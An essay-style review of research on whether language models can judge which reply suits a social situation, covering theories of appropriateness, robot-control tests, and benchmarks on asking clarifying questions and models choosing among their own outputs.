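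A board position is much simpler than a friendship, though, because the moves fully determine it, whereas a chat may not show whether the woman is relieved or ashamed. Learning a rare distinction also reduces the training loss very little. If only one chat in 10,000 required telling the two groups apart, doing so would lower it by about 0.00005 bits per chat on average. The model doesn't have to learn about each group separately, since clues such as earlier jokes recur in many groups, but a custom with no common clues will barely affect training.

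Training a model to predict text also rewards it for predicting what people actually say, including clumsy condolences. Further training on raters' comparisons can correct some of this because it adds direct feedback about fit. Ordinary text contains that feedback only indirectly, such as when someone replies "too soon".

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, compare raters to a jury. A company may instruct them to judge fit by its rubric and set aside their personal preferences. A model trained this way learns what the company considers suitable for its product, which may differ from what the raters would say to their friends.

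### Appropriateness as precedent and approval

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also offer the fullest account of what a model would have to learn. They use "appropriateness" to mean whatever prescribes or rules out conduct, dress or speech in a given context. In their theory, these standards come from social life and are partly arbitrary, so a group could have settled on different ones.

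A convention is a behaviour that people repeat because others have done it before. English speakers answer the phone with "hello", for example, although another word would work as well. A sanction is anything that conveys approval or disapproval, from a prison sentence to a nervous laugh. When people across a society habitually approve or disapprove of the same behaviour, even among strangers, a norm forms. Friends and families develop their own standards from their shared history.

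Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to convention by imagining a change in someone's memory. Let $m$ be what a person remembers, $o$ what they now observe, and $a$ their usual response. Let $m'$ be the same memory with past instances of $a$ replaced by another response, $a'$. In simplified notation, the person is sensitive to convention if

$$p(a \mid o, m') < p(a \mid o, m) \quad\text{and}\quad p(a' \mid o, m') > p(a \mid o, m')$$

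If every "hello" in a person's memory became "duck duck duck", that person would start answering the phone with "duck duck duck". Similarly, a person is sensitive to sanctions if adding a memory of someone disapproving of an action $a$ makes that person less likely to do $a$. Researchers could run both tests on a language model by editing the chat history in its context window.

This theory offers a reply to the argument that judgment requires having something at stake. It holds that a sanction works as information, so people can learn from it without being hurt by it. People learn from gossip about others' mistakes, and a model can read a lot of gossip. Haugeland would probably answer that someone who has never felt shame will misread the gossip. Both positions predict that models will succeed where disapproval is explicit, so subtle cases would be a better test.

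Leibo and colleagues suggest that people may work out what is appropriate much as a language model generates text. The brain combines what a person perceives and remembers, then completes the pattern. In effect, the person answers three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here? For example, if Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana, the likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will likely eat the banana instead. On this account, the hippocampus first stores an explicit rule, which the person recalls and follows. With practice, the neocortex absorbs the rule, and the person follows it without recalling it. In a language model, the nearest equivalent to the recalled rule is an instruction in the prompt, and the nearest equivalent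 to the absorbed rule is a tendency in the trained weights.

The evidence for this account of the brain is thin. Leibo and colleagues point to patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. When researchers prompt an action through one hemisphere and ask the other to explain it, the patients confidently invent a reason. This suggests that explanations can come from pattern completion, but it is weaker evidence about how people chose the action. Leibo and colleagues also concede that theories based on reward could account for the same behaviour, and they prefer their own because they find it simpler. Their theory can accommodate almost any choice, so observing people's choices gives it little support.

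### A comedy writer and a customer-service representative

Different outputs suit a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service representative, even if the same model does both jobs. Leibo and colleagues imagine a phone with two icons, a blue one labelled "Tech Support" and a red one labelled "Comedy Writing Assistant". Both apps run the same model, which can do either task through either app. But a user who taps the red icon has accepted different norms, and so has little reason to complain about getting a joke.

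Suppose someone types "my laptop died an hour before my deadline". In a support app, the model should ask whether any lights come on, while in a comedy app it might write the laptop's obituary. The obituary could be just as funny in the support app, but only the comedy app's user has asked for it.

Leibo and colleagues argue that a model that tries to satisfy every audience at once ends up sounding like a corporate helpline, which suits a company's representative but not a friend. They prefer many versions of a model, each adapted by the community or developer using it. Written rules would cover broad prohibitions such as "no obscenity", and continuing feedback would teach the finer points. The system could also learn from how community members correct one another.

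But the icons make the problem look easier than it is. If a user of the comedy app writes "my father died and I have to give the eulogy", the model can't tell from the label how many jokes to include. The designer and the user have narrowed the range of suitable replies, but the model still has to choose one. Leibo and colleagues expect models to use richer context well once they have it. This is plausible, but their paper supports it mostly with argument.

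Learning from approval also has dangers. In 2016, a group of users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive language, and it had no way to judge which users to trust. Leibo and colleagues suggest testing newly learned norms before using them. They also acknowledge that appropriate behaviour can be unjust. In one study they cite, coworkers asked women more often than men to take on unrewarding tasks, and the women agreed more often. A model that learned what is appropriate from such behaviour would also learn to expect women to take on these tasks.

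### What images, tools and robot bodies add

If text leaves gaps, other inputs might fill them. Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on both images and text match human judgments of meaning more closely. Tools can also help. For example, a model that can search the law doesn't have to guess the deadline for signing a severance agreement. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. A model with a camera may learn only about patterns of pixels, and attaching a finished language model to a robot does not change what the model learned. They see more promise in systems trained on sight, movement and whether their actions succeed, because such training preserves states that help the robot complete its tasks.

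In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested how well general-purpose models can control robots without such training. It gave models from several companies control of a real four-legged robot and of simulated robots, including a humanoid, a four-legged robot and an arm. The models could set the motors directly, write a control program, train a controller, or give high-level commands to an existing controller that handled movement.

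The models mostly failed when they controlled robots directly. On kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, models that moved the arm step by step succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of attempts. No model got the collapsed humanoid to stand up. The researchers had even paused the simulator while the models computed each command, because real-time control of the legged robots would need about 83 commands a second and the models produced fewer than one. Several models did much better at writing programs that kept the four-legged robot balanced. When a ready-made controller handled its walking, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across eleven tasks that tested navigation and spatial reasoning.

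These results roughly match what people write down. They have written many descriptions of putting plates on stoves and a great deal of code, but few accounts of the force each joint needs from moment to moment. The tasks also differ in speed and difficulty, so the match does not prove that gaps in text caused the failures. The tests measure what a model can do with a body it has just received, so they provide little evidence about what it would learn if it had one from the start.

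In one test that bears more directly on selection, models supervised a separate system that turned camera images and instructions into robot arm movements, and could reject its proposals. Newer models were better at recognising proposals that would fail, but the combination still did worse overall than the arm system on its own. The strongest models did improve results on tasks that the arm system could not do alone. A model's judgement can therefore help with some candidate actions and do harm with others, and an average over all tasks may hide the difference.

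### Situations that are new or that nobody wrote about

The most serious objection to the learned-from-text view is that imitating people's choices only works in situations where people have already chosen. Millière and Buckner put this in statistical terms, distinguishing interpolation (handling cases close to the training examples) from extrapolation (handling cases far from them). Sceptics say that models can interpolate but often fail to extrapolate, and point out that small changes in wording can ruin a model's performance on a task it seemed to have mastered.

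Holders of the view reply that models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, so they cannot be just tables of past replies. Models can also extend a rule beyond the examples they learned it from. Millière and Buckner describe models that had seen only sentences in which the subject was next to its verb, but still made the two agree when many words came between them. This is good evidence about grammar, but tact is less regular, so the result may not extend to it.

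Leibo and colleagues add that people handle some new situations by following explicit instructions. Someone who has never played a card game can play it acceptably after hearing the rules, and a model can likewise follow rules in its prompt. Unstated norms are harder to follow. People cannot say precisely how close to stand in conversation, but they learn it from examples. A model can also learn unstated norms from examples if the behaviour leaves traces in its data, as joking in a group chat often does and standing too close rarely does.

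Berman and colleagues also tested models in a new situation by inventing TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game that no model had seen, in which the player tries to keep a ball in the air. On their first attempts, newer Claude models did about as well as older ones, but they improved much more on later attempts, after seeing what had gone wrong. The newer models did adapt to something new, but this kind of adaptation depends on having another try. In a conversation, it can come too late, as when a model learns from the silence after its joke that the group wanted sympathy.

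People also struggle with unfamiliar situations. Leibo and colleagues borrow a story from the philosopher Peter Railton about Martha, a professor stranded overnight in Dallas. She phones an old college friend without hesitating and ends up staying at her home. If she had been stranded in Tokyo, she would have hesitated to phone Kisho, a friend from the same years. Even though she has a body, feelings and a friendship to lose, she would not know whether a sudden call would be rude or whether he would feel obliged to entertain her.

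## The view that what is missing is information about the situation

In Tokyo, Martha doesn't know how Kisho would take her call. If she did, she could choose as easily as she did in Dallas. On the missing-information view, language models are in her position most of the time. They get a few lines of text from a stranger, and what looks like poor judgment is often a guess about information the text didn't include.

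### A limit on every judge

The best argument for this view is mathematical. Let $X$ be the prompt, $A$ the right answer, and $C$ some fact about the case. If the answer depends on $C$ and the prompt does not settle $C$, then

$$I(A;C \mid X) = H(A \mid X) - H(A \mid X, C) > 0$$

Here $H(A \mid X)$ is how uncertain the answer remains, in bits, to someone who has read the prompt, and $H(A \mid X, C)$ is how uncertain it remains to someone who also knows the fact. The difference is the information that the fact would add. When it is above zero, the prompt leaves more than one answer open, and a judge who sees only the prompt cannot be right more often than

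$$\max_a P(A = a \mid X)$$

which is how often the likeliest answer is the right one.

Suppose people ask "Should I take an umbrella?" and need one on 30% of days. A judge without a forecast does best by always saying no, and is right 70% of the time. A model that said yes at random 30% of the time, to match the odds, would be right only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). Generating ten candidate outputs would not help, because nothing in the prompt shows which answer is right. An accurate forecast, or asking someone who has seen it, raises the maximum accuracy to 100%.

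The limit applies equally to people. Having a body, or a strong wish to stay dry, would not get anyone past 70%, so the sceptics cannot attribute this kind of failure to the nature of models. But we cannot tell from this argument how often prompts leave the answer open, or by how much. Guessing sometimes works well. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical test meant to measure how well models ask questions, on which a model with 30 billion parameters got roughly 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete opening description alone.

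A fact can also be informative without making a judge more accurate. Suppose the forecast says only "cloudy" or "clear", each half the time, and the chance of needing an umbrella is 45% on cloudy days and 15% on clear ones. The best advice is not to take an umbrella in either case, so the judge is right 70% of the time, the same as without the forecast. A judge therefore needs the facts that could change the choice, and has to distinguish them from the many others.

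### How people find out what they need to know

People deal with such gaps by building common ground. According to the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues, they do this together, checking at each turn of a conversation that they have understood one another. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took three "grounding acts" from this research.

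A clarification clears up something a person has already said. When a student says that leading the class is like being president or mayor, the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up asks for something new, as when someone says that friends at work are upset about the speaker leaving for another job, and the listener asks whether the speaker is happy about the new position. If a question sounds odd with "OK" in front of it, it is probably a clarification rather than a follow-up. An acknowledgment, such as "I see", tells the speaker that the listener has understood.

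In the group chat, "Do you mean today was your last day?" would be a clarification, and "How do you feel about it?" would be a follow-up. The answer to the follow-up would help a lot in choosing between the joke and the condolence.

### What preference training did to grounding acts

The 2023 study mostly tested GPT-3.5, so its figures are out of date, but it compared models with people in the same situations. Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. Wherever the supporter, teacher or persuader spoke, they gave the model everything said up to that point and had it write the next message instead. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both versions.

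On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and the model in 11%. People asked for clarification in 3% of messages, and the model never did.

The researchers also measured how closely the model's timing of these acts matched people's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups and almost 0 for clarifications. People agreed with each other much more, but still only moderately (about 0.38 in the emotional support conversations), so there is seldom a single right moment to ask.

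To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate example answers, and its agreement with people did not change. In the second, preference training, it learned from comparisons between replies, and its agreement fell for all three acts as training went on. It also used fewer follow-ups but more acknowledgments. In another family of models, trained on human feedback, both agreement and frequency fell. The evidence that preference training made models worse at choosing when to ask is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them ask less.

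The comparison data suggest a reason. In the set used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Someone comparing two replies to a single message sees a question next to an answer, but not the better answer that the question might have led to.

### Conversations that go wrong

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in real use, analysing logs from two chatbot services along with conversations in which a person played the assistant. Chatbot users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages and reworded an earlier request in 5%. When the assistant was a person, those figures were 3% and 4%. Breakdowns also tended to persist. In one of the logs, 12% of first turns signalled a breakdown, but after one such turn, the next had a 30% chance of signalling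 another.

The study is best known for finding that models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification. The humans in that comparison were the models' users, who asked in 6% of their messages, while the models asked in 2%. People who played the assistant also asked in only 2% of their messages, so the gap may reflect the assistant's role as much as any defect in models. A clearer difference is that 45% of models' messages gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% of human assistants' messages. A model can avoid asking by writing a long answer that covers several possible meanings, but the user then has to find the relevant part.

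From these logs, Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests. The model should ask a clarifying question for some, ask a follow-up question for others, and just answer the rest. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. The models almost always just answered, so they were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on 2% of those that did.

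The benchmark's idea of a right response is debatable, however. A program chose the requests by predicting how users would react, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance. One request that supposedly needs clarification is for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. Many people would be satisfied with an answer that named a likely winner and said the result was uncertain, but RIFTS would count it as wrong. A small Llama model's score rose to 54% when a similar program determined when it should ask for clarification, but some of that gain may come from the same kind of program having chosen the requests.

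### Acting before looking

An assistant that carries out actions gives a firmer test, because researchers can check what it did. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, January 2026) puts models in charge of a simulated car with 58 tools and 19 rules. Some requests are ambiguous, such as when a driver asks the assistant to open the sunroof but doesn't say how far. The model should first look for the answer, in this case a stored preference for 50%, and ask the driver only if several options remain. The benchmark counts an unnecessary question as a failure.

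In one run, a model checked the weather, warned the driver that it was raining and −9°C, and sensibly asked for confirmation before opening the sunroof. Once the driver confirmed, it opened the sunroof all the way because it had never looked up the driver's preference, which would have settled how far to open it.

Kirmayr and colleagues ran each task three times. GPT-5 solved 68% of the ambiguous tasks at least once but only 36% all three times, and no model solved half of them all three times. The best model on their later leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 46%. About 90% of the GPT-5 failures they examined on these tasks came from acting too early. The simulated driver, also a language model, caused some failures, but too few to explain the result. In five runs of GPT-5, the driver's mistakes were the only reason for failure on 4 of the 50 ambiguous tasks.

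Newer models did not do much better at first. In August, *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 solved 39% of the ambiguous tasks on all three attempts and GLM-5.2 solved 48%. The gap between occasional and consistent success supports part of the missing-information view. A model that solves a task once can find the fact and use it, so it fails on other attempts because it does not consistently look for the fact.

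### Whether current models ask

The most direct test of this view is to give models the missing facts and see whether they still fail. Koutsopoulos, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses to shifts. When facts were missing, the models' first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of the tasks, depending on the model. When the models had all the facts from the start, this fell to 5% to 28%. Missing facts therefore explain most of these failures, but not the ones that remained. In other experiments too, models have failed to use a decisive fact that was in the prompt.

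Missing details can do as much damage in research, where the damage is harder to see. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions they gave to AI research agents, then scored the reports against the original questions. One question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers left out the operation, the agent wrote largely about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. For the vaguest questions in one of the three test sets, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.61 to 0.22. The sources it cited supported its claims about as well as before, so a reader would have had little sign that the report answered a different question.

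No agent could have reconstructed everything the researchers removed, so some loss of quality was unavoidable. But an agent could have asked for the missing information, and GPT-5.4 did so for only 13% to 18% of the vaguest questions. More often, it answered without indicating that anything was missing. Agents sometimes stated an assumption instead, but those reports usually lost even more quality than reports that didn't mention missing information, perhaps because agents state assumptions mainly when a question is very unclear.

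More recent models still rarely ask clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users with different personalities give tasks to agents that operate a computer. On information-finding tasks, where users most often leave out requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model did so in more than 5%.

*EA-Bench* (2026) gives examples of what models do instead. In one, GPT-5.5 had to buy sleeping pads for a camping trip, and the number depended on whether to count those a friend, Sam, had conditionally promised to bring. It decided not to count them and ordered four without asking. That decision might have been reasonable for someone who knew Sam, but the model had no basis for it. Given the full information, it completed the same task correctly.

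Models ask much more readily when the task makes asking an obvious option. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how models sort reports of incidents that may have harmed patients, and lets them ask for a missing fact. On 1,362 reports with something missing, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models averaged about one question per report, usually the right number. Several weaker models often didn't ask, and one small model asked four or more questions on most reports but rarely about what was missing. So the best models can ask when the need is clear, and when they don't ask elsewhere, that may partly be because of how developers set up the task.

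### Noticing that something is missing

Sceptics can accept all these results and still object that a model must notice that information is missing before it can ask for it. A nurse's schedule depends on who is on leave, not on the colour of the uniforms, and a planner who cannot tell which matters will not know what to ask. Dennett's robots failed because of this relevance problem.

Koutsopoulos and colleagues tested this by including irrelevant facts worded similarly to the important ones. By asking questions, the models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, only slightly more than the 32% to 41% they uncovered of those that did not. The questions in *PersonaCUABench* were no better targeted. Of the 609 questions, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

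Huang and colleagues tested whether models notice that a problem lacks information separately from whether they know which information it lacks. In their logic problems, a fixed number of unknown facts determines the answer, so the researchers know what a model should ask. The models almost never mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When they had to choose which facts to request, no model picked exactly the right pair on more than 40% of problems. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. The models solved the problems once the researchers supplied the facts, so weak logic does not explain the failures.

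Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, argue that models often recognise ambiguity but don't point it out. When asked whether an ambiguous trivia question was ambiguous, most of the models they tested could recognise that it was, often in 60% to 80% of cases. When asked to answer the same questions, they requested clarification in about 5% of cases at most. The result has weaknesses besides the age of the models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success in the first task came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". The second task also told them to answer, which discourages requests for clarification.

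Defenders of the missing-information view can reply that noticing is a skill models can learn from written advice. Wu and colleagues had a model compare successful and failed attempts at the car tasks and write short guides on what to check before each kind of action. GPT-5.5's consistent success on the ambiguous tasks rose from 39% to 95% when these guides were in its prompt. When a driver said "turn on the beams" in the dark, the model with the guides checked the lights, found the low beams already on, and asked whether the driver meant the high beams. Without the guides, it had switched on the low beams.

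The guides came partly from the tasks that Wu and colleagues then used to measure the improvement, so 95% is too high. On 30 hidden tasks of all types, the guides raised the consistent success of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 50% to 70%, which is still a large gain from text alone. But the advice covers one car, whose designers know in advance what can be ambiguous. Nobody can write such a guide for every group of friends, so outside familiar settings the missing-information view still needs to explain how a model works out which facts matter. It also needs to explain why the model guessed instead of asking, since missing facts only explain why the guess was wrong.

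### When a question is the wrong response

A model could avoid many wrong guesses by asking about everything, but its questions would often be a poor fit too. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 in 2023 to ask more questions, follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of its emotional support messages, above the human rate of 28%. Its timing improved for follow-up questions but became slightly worse than chance for clarifying questions.

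Newer models sometimes ask unnecessary questions and sometimes ask too few. In *LHAW* (2026), an LLM judge assessed the trials in which agents asked at least one question. It found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of these trials, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. In programming, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), asking more questions often doesn't improve the result or even makes it worse, because the answers add irrelevant or unusable material to the context.

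Decision theory offers a way to decide when to ask, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) takes it as a starting point. Let $U(a, C)$ be how well action $a$ turns out when the fact is $C$. Learning the fact is then worth

$$V = \mathbb{E}_C\big[\max_a U(a, C)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_C\big[U(a, C)\big]$$

which is the average result of choosing with the fact, minus the best average result of choosing without it. A question is worth asking if $V$ is greater than the trouble it causes. Suppose that getting soaked costs 10 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 1. Without a forecast, the best policy is now to take the umbrella every day, at an average cost of 0.7. A perfect forecast would reduce that to zero, so it is worth 0.7, and anyone who would find it more trouble than that to check should just take the umbrella. The calculation becomes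 harder when one answer makes a better second question possible, since the first question may then be worth asking even if its own answer changes nothing.

This view also assumes that the other person will supply the missing fact, which real people often don't. In sessions with 19 participants, Koutsopoulos and colleagues found that 43% of people's replies to an incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Tests with simulated users may therefore make asking look more useful than it is.

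In the group chat, the friend who wants a draft can easily answer one question about how the group usually takes bad news, and the answer could change which reply is best. The model would need to be more careful about asking questions if it were writing to the woman herself. It could advise her better if it knew whether she has signed anything, when her notice ends and how she feels about the job, but three questions in a row could feel like an interview to someone who has just lost her job.

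## Can models pick the best of their own outputs?

After the friend has explained how the group takes bad news, the model must still choose which of its drafts to send. It might choose badly even with every fact it needs, so experiments on choosing can help separate poor judgment from missing information. Most of these experiments use maths problems or trivia, where researchers can easily count how often the chosen answer is right.

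### How much a model could gain by choosing

Suppose a model produces $n$ candidates $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for a prompt $x$, and let $s(x, y)$ be a candidate's score, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over many prompts, a random draw, the model's own choice and a perfect picker earn

$$S_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(x, y_i)\Big], \quad S_{\text{chosen}} = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x, y_{\text{chosen}})\big], \quad S_{\text{perfect}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i s(x, y_i)\big]$$

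One common measure of the generation–evaluation gap is $S_{\text{chosen}} - S_{\text{random}}$, or how much a model's score improves when it chooses among its candidate outputs instead of picking one at random. A random pick scores the same on average as answering once.

For example, suppose a model writes four independent candidates, each with a 60% chance of being right. A random pick scores 60%. All four are wrong with probability $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%, so a perfect picker scores 97.4%. If the model's own picks are right 66% of the time, it has captured

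$$\frac{66 - 60}{97.4 - 60} \approx 16\%$$

of the possible gain. This ratio is only an illustration, but it shows why a gain of six points can be less impressive than it sounds.

In practice, a model's answers to the same question are rarely independent. If a model always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, a random draw scores 60%, and even a perfect picker could not do better. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) therefore compares ways of choosing only on prompts where a model's 32 samples include both right and wrong answers. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, picking the most common answer was wrong on 24.7% of these prompts, while a verifier trained for the task was wrong on 3.1%.

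Researchers also use "gap" for other comparisons, such as how well a model chooses compared with people, or how it judges answers compared with how likely it is to write them. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so studies that seem to contradict each other are often compatible.

### The early negative results

In 2023, choosing looked like a clear weakness. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two versions of the same tasks, using 13 datasets that covered dialogue, reading, summaries, common sense and inference. In one version, the model wrote an answer, and crowd workers judged whether it was correct. In the other, the model picked the right answer from a list. For comparison, workers also picked answers from the lists and judged reference answers that people had written. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one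 model beat people at writing but lost to them at picking, and on 7 both models did.

The results depended heavily on how obviously wrong the other options were. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the other summaries were far off the topic, but only 19% of the time when they had only subtle faults. People remained consistently accurate. West and colleagues also questioned models about text the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

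In this study, GPT-4 picked worse than people did, but it might still have picked better than chance. It was also not choosing among its own drafts. Workers who compared answers directly often preferred GPT-4's to human-written ones because GPT-4's were longer, more elegant and more informative. A group of joking friends may want none of those qualities, so the finding that GPT-4 wrote better than people may not hold for the group chat.

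*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can pick the best of their own answers. The models ranged from the small Phi-3 to GPT-4 Turbo, and the tasks were school maths, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions. The researchers scored a randomly chosen answer from each model, then showed the model all its answers and scored the one it picked as best. In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's pick was not reliably better than the random choice. On maths, GPT-4 Turbo scored 93.6% with random choices and 94.3% with its own picks. On trivia, the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 37% to 20% when it picked.

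The maths problems contained all the facts needed to solve them, so the missing-information view cannot explain these results. Misunderstanding the instruction to choose doesn't explain them well either, because the models chose much better when Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong trivia answers with answers to unrelated questions. The models had mostly failed to distinguish right answers from plausible wrong answers they had generated.

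But "not reliably better" does not mean "no better". The open-ended task had only 160 prompts, too few to reveal a small gain, and GPT-4 Turbo could not have gained more than 6.4 points on maths. The researchers also set the temperature fairly low to keep all the candidates probable, which must have made many of the candidates agree. The strongest models gained a little on almost every task, which was already some reason to expect later models to do better.

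Jiang and colleagues suspected that training models to predict the next word was part of the reason they gained little from choosing among their own outputs. Two older models, trained partly to fill gaps in text, gained more, and one's score on the misconception questions rose from 20% to 26%. These two models also had different training data from the others, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

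### Small models that choose better stories

Later results are more favourable, even for small models and a task without an answer key. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, write several short stories for each prompt. Each model then compared every pair of its stories and selected the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 judged the selected stories against ones the same model had written without selection. The selected stories won more than half the time even when the model had only two to choose from. Their advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

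Comparing drafts in pairs may explain part of the improvement since 2024. Comparing every pair among ten drafts takes 45 comparisons, whereas Jiang and colleagues asked for a single pick from a list. A model may be able to tell which of two stories is better but judge less reliably when it has to consider ten at once.

GPT-5.2 might favor the same kinds of stories as the smaller models, so its preference for the selected stories does not prove that people would like them more. But Motwani and colleagues also used the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts on its own stories to train it, and human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons, so the verdicts must have contained some information about what readers like. During training, the model judged stories by a prepared list of criteria, introduced one at a time, so it did not have to work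 out for itself what makes a story good.

### When a model disagrees with itself

A pick reveals only which candidate came first. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, examined whether a model's verdict on every candidate matches its tendency to write that candidate. For a possible answer $A$, they calculated two scores:

$$l_G = \log\frac{P(A)}{1 - P(A)}, \qquad l_V = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

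Here $P(A)$ is the probability that the model begins its answer with the first token of $A$, and $P(\text{yes})$ is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether $A$ is right. The researchers measured how strongly the two scores correlate across many questions and candidate answers. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

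For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.76 on questions about categories, 0.58 on whether one word could replace another in a given sentence, and 0.19 on trivia, where the researchers had only correct answers to test. In one example, the model's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. In another, it answered "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but was unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal".

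The olive answers contradict each other, but the poodle answers don't necessarily. Most people would complete the sentence with "dog", so the low probability of "mammal" may reflect how well the word suits the sentence, while the "yes" reflects what is true. If the probabilities and the yes-or-no answers were perfectly correlated, this difference would disappear, and a model needs it to choose replies that fit. For example, all four drafts for the group chat could be truthful even if three were wrong for the group.

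Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to rank answers in the same order when judging them as when generating them. This raised the correlation between generation and judgment by about 0.32 on average, and from 0.58 to 0.77 on the word-replacement task. But on that task, Gemma's accuracy in generating suitable words fell from 78% to 51%. Consistency doesn't guarantee good judgment, since a model that always writes condolences and always approves of them is perfectly consistent even when condolences don't fit the situation.

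### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

Models sometimes judge answers better than they produce them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) traced one such gap, in factual knowledge, to its source in training. They distinguish this factual gap from computational gaps, where checking a solution takes less work than finding one, and aesthetic gaps, where someone can recognise great prose but not write it. Choosing a reply for a group chat is probably closest to an aesthetic gap, but factual gaps are much easier to trace to particular training text.

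The researchers invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of these facts and regularly tested whether each model could state a fact and whether it could tell a true version from a false one. All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. With more training, most became good at both, and the gap closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to state the original facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

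The gap therefore appeared only within a certain range of exposure. A model that has hardly seen a fact can neither state nor recognise it, and one that has seen it often enough can do both. Commercial models showed a similar pattern with real data. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If two people disagreed about a score and one of them was right, asking the model about each proposal separately would identify the correct score about 70% of the time ($0.80 \times 0.88$) and the wrong one about 2% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model would accept both scores or neither.

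But the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model may have more trouble rejecting its own mistakes because they already seemed plausible to it. The experiment by Davidson and colleagues also shows a risk in relying on recognition, since models trained on a changed version of a fact stated the new version but often accepted the old one as well. Nobody has shown that models handle customs the same way, but if they do, a model could write by the current custom and still approve a draft that follows an outdated one.

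Davidson and colleagues also discuss the opposite result from West and colleagues, in which models wrote better than they judged. They suggest that the two studies measured different kinds of task, possibly with different mechanisms, and leave open why the gap between writing and judging changes direction.

### When a second look catches a mistake

A model can also judge its answer after giving it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested five small open models by having them answer multiple-choice questions and then give the probability that each answer was correct. The study measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence ratings would score 0.5, and perfect ones would score 1.

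The second look helped Qwen-7B much more on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, than on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. On ARC-Challenge, its original confidence, based on the average probability of the tokens in its answer, scored 0.555, and its verdict on its own answer scored 0.886. On TruthfulQA, the score rose from 0.593 to 0.667. TinyLlama's score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which means that it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

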